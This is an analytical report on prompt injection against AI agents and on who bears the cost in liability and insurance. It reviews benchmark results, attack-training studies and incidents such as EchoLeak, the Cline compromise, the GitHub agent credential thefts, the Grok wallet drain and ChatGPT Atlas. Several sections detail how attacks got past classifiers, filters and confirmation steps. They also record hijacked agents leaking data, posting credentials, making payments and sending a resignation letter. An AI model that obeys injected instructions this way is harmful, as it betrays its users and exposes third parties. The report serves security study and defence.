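# Prompt injection and the economics and liability of autonomous AI agents

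## Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The name dates from 2022. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that the attack has ranked first since 2023 on the OWASP foundation's list of risks to language-model applications.

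When models could only write text, a successful injection mostly produced a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent is an AI system that can also take actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. An attacker who controls an agent's instructions can therefore use those tools with the user's permissions.

In direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection comes from someone who may have no access to the system, and who leaves text in a web page, document or email that an agent later reads for its user. The indirect form matters more for liability because the user is a victim of the attack.

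Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives its sales manager an agent that can read the company mailbox, open the customer files and send email. The manager asks it to go through the new messages and answer the routine ones. One is from an unknown sender asking about delivery times. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added a paragraph telling any AI assistant handling the mailbox that company policy requires a copy of the customer price list with every delivery enquiry. The manager glances at the message and sees only the question. The agent receives both parts as text. It looks up the delivery times, attaches the price list from the customer files and replies.

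The agent had permission for every step it took, and nobody guessed a password or installed a program. The wholesaler would have lost the same document if the agent had mixed up two files and attached the price list by mistake, but here an outsider chose the action. Courts and insurers may treat those two losses quite differently, even where the damage is identical.

### Instructions and data in one stream

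The cause is how a language model takes in its input. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything so far. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the model makes no distinction between data and instructions; "there is only ever 'next token'".

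The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack that many security professionals use as a guide to prompt injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless website might paste whatever a visitor types in the surname box into a database command, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL there can make the database return its contents. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database interprets that command. The program sends the surname separately, and the database treats it only as a value, so any SQL in it does not run.

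A language model has no such blank to fill. Developers can label the emails as untrusted data, and David C accepts that labels make an attack harder, but a label is text in the same sequence, so an attacker can forge one. (An attack called ChatInject does roughly this by imitating the formatting that separates speakers' turns.) Developers can also train the model to rank instructions above anything in the data, or run a detector over incoming content. Filters for known phrases work worst, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. All of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one.

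The agent also cannot simply refuse when something looks suspicious. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts indirect injection with a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and a refusal is enough to stop the attack. The wholesaler's agent has to ignore the hidden paragraph and still answer the question about delivery in the same message.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has privileges an outsider lacks and the outsider can get it to misuse them. He therefore advises designers to assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that text cannot override.

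The claim that no complete fix exists rests on how current models work, and nobody has proved that a different architecture could not do better. David C himself says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Designs such as CaMeL already resist injected text by construction, but they restrict what the agent can do. For general-purpose agents, developers broadly agree with the NCSC, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The security technologist Bruce Schneier was blunter in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) republished: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but determined attackers still succeed some of the time.

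### The lethal trifecta

In 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, named the most dangerous configuration the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it when it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The wholesaler's agent meets all three conditions because it can read the customer files, receives email from anyone and can send email.

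Removing any one of them stops the theft. An agent without access to the customer files has no price list to leak, and one that reads only messages from colleagues never sees the stranger's instructions. If the agent can draft replies but not send them, the price list can't get out unless the manager sends the draft. But each of these restrictions makes the agent harder to sell, because people buy an email agent to read strangers' messages, consult the files and reply.

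The trifecta is an incomplete test of safety because it only describes data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can pay invoices or delete files can do serious damage without access to any private data. Permission scoping therefore has to limit what an agent can do as well as what it can read.

### How testers measure resistance

Since nobody can rule out injections, developers measure how often they work. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in a given test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Some testers count scenarios instead of single attempts, so a scenario in which 149 attempts fail and the 150th succeeds counts as a full success for the attacker.

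A static test replays a list of injections written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker, now usually another language model, watches what the agent does, rewrites the injection and tries again. Damianakis and Psounis cite a re-examination of twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against adaptive attackers, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

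Adaptive tests have the opposite bias. Damianakis and Psounis tell their own automated attacker exactly what task the user has set and let it try repeatedly. A real attacker rarely knows the task and risks detection with every failed attempt. They say their rates do not estimate risk in the wild. Such a test can still rank models under the same conditions, and the results varied widely. On a standard set of office-type tasks, their attacker succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, a model with freely downloadable weights. None of the four adaptive attackers they ran succeeded in more than 6.2% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

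### Results in late 2026

Developers publish many of their injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, it reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic also disclosed that the newer model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Damianakis and Psounis cite the same card as reporting that training the model to recognise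 injections in the output of its tools had left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol put its robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect shortfall, nearly 3%, is almost 300 times the direct one, and it is the one that matters for an agent reading strangers' email.

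Even a well-resourced adaptive test can overstate a model's resistance to prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis describe results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which also covers a sister model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. It withstood the attacker in only 36% when Google's testers restricted the attacker to a single family of tricks, which fake the structure of a conversation. Since the restricted attacker did better, the unrestricted one had evidently missed some attacks that work.

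Outside testers report higher rates for some of the same models. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, built *FrontierBreach* by planting attacks in GDPval, a public set of professional work tasks. It generalised the attacks from real incidents and aimed them at consequences such as data theft or ransomware. It ran every model at medium reasoning effort, with k=5 (by convention, five tries per case). Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later addition, did best at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% each. Grok 4.5 came last at 91.4%. The leaders' margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so the order of adjacent models in the top five is unreliable.

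*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition for human attackers that Gray Swan designed with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model.

Claude Opus 5 thus has three published success rates: 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%. All three could be correct, because the tests differed in the kind of attack, the tools the agent could use and the rule for counting a success. Anthropic tested a browser agent in its own software, Gray Swan ran a general set of injections with 15 attempts, and PromptArmor hid its attacks in long office tasks. Comparing a 2% rate in one test with a 4% rate in another therefore doesn't show which model is safer. The true rate could also be above zero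 in the test that found no successes. If its 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The testers also have different incentives, since a developer benefits from a low rate and PromptArmor advertises its ability to break models that other tests cannot.

One way to make test results comparable is to hold everything constant except the factor under study. In October, Salbego (2026) proposed such a method in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models that combined adaptive attacks with isolated variables. Until testers agree on a method like this, buyers can compare models within one table of results but not across tables.

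Some widely quoted figures rate agents' exposure and defences rather than how often attacks succeed. In June 2026 the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) review scored 100 commercial and public agents on how many ways an attacker can reach them, how much damage a hijack could do and what controls are in place. It placed 11% in its best category, for agents whose strong defences match their wide exposure, and rated coding agents and agents that operate a computer as the riskiest. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reported this under the headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document", which claims more than the review measured. The scores may still be more useful to an insurer or a buyer than success rates, since they take account of what a hijacked agent could reach.

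### Training on more attacks

Developers harden a model by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them, but a larger collection does not always give a stronger defence. In November 2026, He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and attacked both copies on 40 new tasks with three methods that had not been used in training. The most effective of the three succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

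The proposed explanation is that attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by rewording that trick. The model may then train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and learn little about other tricks.

The evidence is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the gap is 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 that He and colleagues chose because simple attacks already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. In the three other combinations of model and training method, the larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence twice, by only one or two tasks, and a slightly better one once. So the experiment shows that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but not that they usually produce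 a worse one.

When He and colleagues rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of trick, the trained models resisted almost all static attacks, and adaptive attackers broke between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested, an improvement on 27.5%. After conventional hardening, the second model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, completed between 15% and 30% of ordinary tasks, depending on the method, down from 40% before training. A vendor's statement that it trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks is little evidence that the agent is secure unless the vendor also says how different the attacks were.

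### Repeated exposure

An attack's success rate is measured per attempt, but a company needs to know its risk over a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, which is lower than most of the results above, the agent resists 1,000 attempts in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 693rd attempt and 95% at the 2,995th. These counts include only hostile messages, not all the mail an agent reads, but sending another hostile message costs an attacker almost nothing.

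Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can mislead in either direction. It overstates the danger when some situations are much weaker than others. VentureBeat reported an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% at the eighth try and come very close to 100% soon afterwards. Presumably the attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others. With safeguards on, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

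The formula understates the danger when attackers learn. Someone who watches how an agent responds can make the hundredth message much better than the first, so a success rate measured on single, fixed attempts is too low a starting point. The attacker can also practise on a private copy of the same product, where failures have no consequences and go unnoticed.

Dependence between companies matters even more to an insurer. If 1,000 firms use the same agent and each faces one attack with a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of hijacks is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 37% chance of no hijacks, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a tiny chance of more than five. If all the firms share one flaw that the attacker either can or can't exploit, there is a 99.9% chance of no hijacks and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 firms are hijacked together.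 An insurer can cover independent losses out of ordinary premiums, but to cover shared losses it needs capital that it may never use or may need all at once.

Competition results suggest that different models share flaws. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks in an earlier contest succeeded, about one in thirty. The contest tested agents running on 22 models, and attacks transferred from one model to another at a high rate. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the same kind of contest from the research organisation FAR.AI, put the transfer rate at 15% to 50% depending on the model. Firms that buy from different vendors are therefore less diversified than they appear.

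### Residual risk and the least-cost avoider

Residual risk is what remains after every precaution worth taking. A company can treat the residual risk from most software flaws as lasting only briefly, until the next update, but the risk from prompt injection persists. David C concludes that a language model may be unsuitable where a system cannot tolerate that risk. In other cases, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and that decision depends on who pays when things go wrong.

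The loss often falls on someone other than the business that uses the agent. The wholesaler's customers never chose the agent and cannot inspect its permissions, yet the leaked file contains their terms. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. To use invented numbers, a 2% chance each year of a hijack that costs the customers $500,000 is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the wholesaler could prevent that loss with a confirmation step, in which the agent waits for a person's approval before sending any file, and the staff time cost $3,000 a year, the precaution would be worth taking, but a wholesaler that bears none of the loss would save $3,000 a year by skipping it.

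Liability can correct this by moving the loss back to a party that can act on it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the loss on the party able to prevent an accident most cheaply, the least-cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the example so far, the least-cost avoider is the wholesaler. It is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may access. But if the vendor, the company that sells the agent, could build the same protection into the product for $50 per customer, the vendor would be the cheaper avoider, and making thousands of deployers each spend $3,000 would waste money.

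The attacker is the wrongdoer, but victims can rarely find the attacker, and those they find can rarely pay. That leaves the vendor and the deployer, whose precautions depend on each other. Only the vendor can retrain the model or change its defaults. The deployer knows which files and payment systems it has connected, and can usually disconnect them most easily. Neither can easily judge the other's precautions, because the vendor does not see every deployment and the deployer has to rely on published success rates from tests that do not resemble its own setup.

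## EchoLeak and the Cline compromise: who bore the costs

The costs of a prompt injection weakness fell on different people in two well-documented incidents. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for every customer at once. In the Cline compromise, a software project used an agent on its own code repository, and the people who had to clean up afterwards had never interacted with that agent.

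### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on the emails and files they can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the message. They only had to ask Copilot a question later that led it to retrieve the email along with the company's own files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards:

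1. Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier meant to detect injections. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through. The email also asked for no mention of itself in any answer.
2. Copilot could not send email, so the data needed another way out. The instructions made Copilot write the confidential data into a web address pointing to the attacker's server. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links from answers but missed a format that puts the address on a separate line.
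3. A link still needs a click, so the attack used an image instead. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, and the request for it carried the data.
4. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains. One of them belonged to Microsoft Teams, which had a preview function that would fetch any address passed to it, including the attacker's.

The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. Willison recognised the attack as an example of the lethal trifecta and noted that similar attacks had already worked against a dozen products. A buyer checking Copilot's features for ways to send data out would probably not have thought of image loading.

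Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711, from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Customers had nothing to install, but they had no warning during the roughly four months between the report and the fix. Keeping the flaw secret protected them from attackers who might have copied the technique, but it also meant that customers could not switch Copilot off in response.

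Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit. It affected a real product, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

Customers could do little to check Microsoft's statement, because the email carried no malware and the data left through a Microsoft service. Detection can be even harder when the agent runs on the vendor's servers. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, could send a user's emails to an attacker from OpenAI's servers, leaving no trace on the user's computer or company network. The vendor then holds most of the evidence and also has the most to lose from finding a theft.

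### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub, where the project's code is hosted. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The report's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explained how an attacker could therefore take over the agent by putting instructions in a title. Claude followed such instructions every time he tested them on a copy of the repository.

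The agent had limited permissions on GitHub and could not publish software. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who hijacked the agent could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and then put altered ones in their place. When the nightly job loaded those files, the attacker's code would run and could steal the tokens, effectively passwords, that Cline used to publish test releases. Those tokens also worked for the main releases.

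Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and tried again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked everything.

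At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The token was probably stolen through the injection. Khan found signs of cache tampering between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that the attacker was a bug hunter who came across Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw. If so, Khan's research helped the attacker, and Cline's silence gave the attacker weeks to exploit the flaw.

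The project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. It states that OpenClaw is not malicious and that Cline's code editor extensions, which are separate from the command-line tool, were unaffected. Neither the advisory nor Khan gives a download count. The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells monitoring for this kind of attack and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected could be much lower. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

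Likhith considers the payload more dangerous than Cline does. OpenClaw runs constantly in the background with broad access to files and commands, and versions before 2026.1.29 had a critical flaw that could give an outsider control. However, the script installed the latest version, which by mid-February should have included the fix. Neither Cline nor Khan reports any subsequent theft. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish software that stole passwords, so the loss was small more because of the attacker's choice than because of Cline's defences. An insurer that based its premiums for this kind of event on the actual losses here would charge too little.

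### Who paid, and who could have prevented it

| | EchoLeak | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Aim Labs | Khan, who also spent over five weeks trying to get an answer |
| Repair | Microsoft | Cline |
| Investigation | Microsoft | Cline, Khan, StepSecurity and users checking their own machines |
| Clean-up | None known | Users who had to remove OpenClaw |
| Cheapest prevention | Microsoft | Cline |

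Microsoft was the least-cost avoider of EchoLeak. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, and one repair on Microsoft's servers protected all of them. A customer could have protected itself only by giving up Copilot or by keeping outside email away from it, which would have made Copilot much less useful. Microsoft paid for the repair, but that doesn't settle who would have paid for the losses if a criminal had found the flaw first and stolen data.

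Cline deployed the hijacked agent and also supplied software to the people who downloaded the tampered release. Khan recommended modest precautions: remove the agent's ability to run commands, stop release jobs from using the shared cache, and publish test releases under separate credentials. Answering his first report would have taken even less effort. Users could have protected themselves by refusing automatic updates, but every user would have had to do this to guard against a mistake that Cline could correct once.

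Cline had little financial reason to be careful on its users' behalf. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 4,000 downloads made a developer spend 15 minutes checking, at $80 an hour. The total loss would be $80,000, compared with $640 for a day of a Cline engineer's time at the same rate. But each developer would lose only $20, and nobody would sue to recover that, whatever the contract allowed.

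Anthropic and GitHub also contributed to the compromise. Anthropic's model followed the planted instructions, and a November 2025 change to GitHub's cache rules let an attacker push out the genuine files within minutes, when previously it could have taken a day. But Cline had chosen the setting that let any GitHub user start the agent, and only Cline knew that its test credentials could publish the real product.

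The release also depended on two human errors, the ignored report and the wrongly deleted token. A lawyer for the affected users could build a case on those errors without showing that Cline should have foreseen prompt injection. An insurer would find it harder to decide on coverage, because a policy might treat a hijacked agent differently from an employee who deletes the wrong token.

### Bounties without advisories

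Khan went public because nobody answered him. Aonan Guan, another security researcher, received replies and payment from three much larger companies, but they told their customers nothing. Working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Guan attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot coding agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three agents read text that outsiders post on GitHub and had access to credentials.

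*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's agent that required only putting instructions in the title of a proposed code change. The agent, whose job was to look for security problems, ran the commands and publicly posted the project's credentials as a "security finding". Google's agent likewise published its own access key.

GitHub had added more protection by withholding sensitive values from the commands Copilot ran, scanning outgoing code for recognisable credentials and restricting network connections. Guan hid instructions in a part of a problem report that GitHub does not display to people. When someone assigned the report to Copilot, the agent read the credentials from another running process and encoded them so the scanner did not recognise them. It then saved them to GitHub, which the network restrictions had to allow.

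Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 in March 2026. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three published an advisory, assigned a CVE number or responded to her questions. Guan told her that some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out. The attacks were demonstrations. GitHub by default withholds credentials from changes that outsiders propose from their own copy of a project, so only projects with looser settings were exposed to that form of the attack.

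The vendors gave their reasons mainly in their replies to Guan. Anthropic told him that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and it added a warning to the documentation to use the tool only on trusted contributions. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later called the weakness a "previously identified architectural limitation". Google accepted the report, but Guan reports no reason for Google's silence.

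The repairs were narrow. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan pointed out that another would read the same data. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added cautionary text to the model's instructions but left its tools unchanged (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

The vendors have a reasonable argument about the CVE catalogue, since a CVE record works best for a defect that a particular update removes, and no update removes prompt injection from a language model. A commentary republished by ThreatCluster criticizes vendors for calling flaws in their own AI "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". Guan's finding was also more specific than a general weakness of language models. These agents could run commands and access credentials while reading strangers' text, and a vendor can change that combination.

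Microsoft had given EchoLeak a CVE number even though its customers had nothing to install. Users of Anthropic's and Google's tools could have acted on a warning, because they choose which version to run and what the tools may access.

Without an advisory, a buyer may not learn that it has a problem. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with public lists of vulnerabilities, and these scanners miss flaws that aren't listed. Counting advisories is also a poor way to choose between vendors, since a vendor that publishes its flaws will look worse than one that pays researchers and doesn't disclose what they find.

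Insurers lose information they would normally use to set prices. They can ask whether an applicant has repaired a numbered vulnerability, but they can't easily ask about one that has no name or public description. An insurer might also cover hundreds of companies whose agents share the same weakness without knowing that a single technique could hijack them all.

A court's decision could depend largely on who knew about the danger. A deployer whose agent leaked a customer's data could argue that nobody had warned it and cite the bounty as evidence that the vendor knew. The vendor could point to its documentation in response. Anthropic's sentence about trusted contributions is a warning of sorts, but a court would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would have seen it, particularly one who installed the tool before Anthropic added the warning.

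### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have started to use prompt injection, but the attacks found so far are mostly crude. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Apart from examples in security articles, most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-generated answers, or efforts to keep AI systems off a site. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and these looked more like experiments than working attacks. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not disclose the starting number. The search covered only known phrases and left out most social media. It would also have missed an attack like EchoLeak, because an archive of public pages does not include private email.

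By July, some campaigns were aimed at money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. When Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites using 26 different models, four made the fraudulent payment. The tests show that the first trick can work, but Mascellino names no victims. The owner of a hijacked agent might also never question a charge as small as $3.

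Criminals are also selling injection tools to one another. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for these tools on closed forums, along with discussion of hiding instructions in calendar invitations and online ads. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some sellers charge by subscription. The advertisements are evidence of demand, but sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

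Some of the most alarming examples are still demonstrations. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack staged by Blue41, a security company that was helping the digital bank bunq test its assistant. Blue41 sent a bunq customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app.

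A theft in May 2026 did cause a financial loss. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service that people can operate through posts on X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an attacker gave the wallet a digital token that appears to have unlocked wider transfer rights. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code, and Grok and Bankr's own agent, Bankrbot, ended up transferring three billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

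Bankr's founder said about 80% of the money had come back and the rest was in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. On those figures, the unrecovered loss would be $30,000 to $40,000. It is less clear who should bear it. The founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. Bankr had created the wallet and decided what could authorise a payment from it, so it could probably have prevented the theft most cheaply, for example by requiring a person to confirm large transfers.

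Google expects more attacks because the economics are changing. Injections used to be difficult to write, and hijacked AI systems often could not reliably carry out the attacker's instructions. Agents can now do more once hijacked, and attackers can use agents to automate the work. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since a victim of an attack like EchoLeak might see only a broken image.

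## ChatGPT Atlas and the limits placed on browser agents

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Anyone with a Mac could install it, and subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in the browser for the user. Once the user signs in to a private account, the agent has the lethal trifecta: it can read the account, it visits pages that strangers have written, and it can send data out by filling in a form.

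OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas without having solved prompt injection, and limited what the agent could do. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warns users that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from sites they have signed in to, and that OpenAI's safeguards "will not stop every attack".

### Limits at launch

For all users, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, it also could not access saved passwords or autofill data.

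Other limits needed the user's cooperation. In logged-out mode, the agent browsed without the user's existing cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to a website, so a hijacked agent would not be signed in to their email or bank account. On sensitive sites such as banks, Watch Mode paused the agent when the user moved away from the tab. The agent also asked for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email.

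Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained these choices on X the day after the launch. He called prompt injection an unsolved problem and recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed logged-out mode but objected that logged-in mode left security decisions to users, which he thought was unfair to almost anyone. He also tried Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent kept working on both after he switched to another application. This was one person's test on the product's second day, but users who relied on Watch Mode that day might have had no protection from it.

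### The December 2025 statement

Two months later, on 22 December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attack that the company's own testers had found. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to write to the chief executive and resign. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email while working and sends the resignation letter instead.

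A language model devised the attack. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and so makes it more likely. The model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model uses that record to revise the draft, and can do this several times before committing to a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage over a criminal's.

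According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company did not publish success rates before and after the update or say how varied the attacks were.

OpenAI also did not explain why the confirmation step for sending email failed to stop the resignation letter. A likely reason appears in the release notes, which state that ChatGPT "is trained to ask" before many important actions. If the model itself decides when to ask, an attacker who misleads it may also be able to stop it from asking.

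In the most quoted sentence of its December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Fortune (2025) reported it alongside a warning from Brave, a competing browser maker, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to indirect injection. OpenAI's goal was to make attacks harder and more expensive. In the meantime, it advised users to stay logged out when a task didn't require their accounts, check each confirmation request carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and take whatever action was needed.

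### What the limits cost

Each of these precautions takes away some of the reason for having an agent.

| Limit | Cost to the user | Risk the user still carries |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The agent cannot use email, customer records or shopping accounts | Deciding when a task justifies signing in |
| Watch Mode | The user has to stay and watch | Noticing a wrong action in time to stop it |
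| Confirmation steps | Interruptions, and delay if the user is away | Approving a harmful action by mistake |
| Narrow instructions | The user has to plan the task | Wording a request too broadly |
| No downloads or saved passwords | The user finishes some tasks by hand | Little from those two sources |

OpenAI has not published measurements of how much these limits slow work down, though its help page for Atlas says that logged-in mode is faster for many tasks. Watch Mode probably takes up the most user time. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper needs ten minutes to enter a batch of supplier payments at the bank, and an agent needs eight. The agent saves the bookkeeper ten minutes if it can work alone, but only two if the bookkeeper has to watch it.

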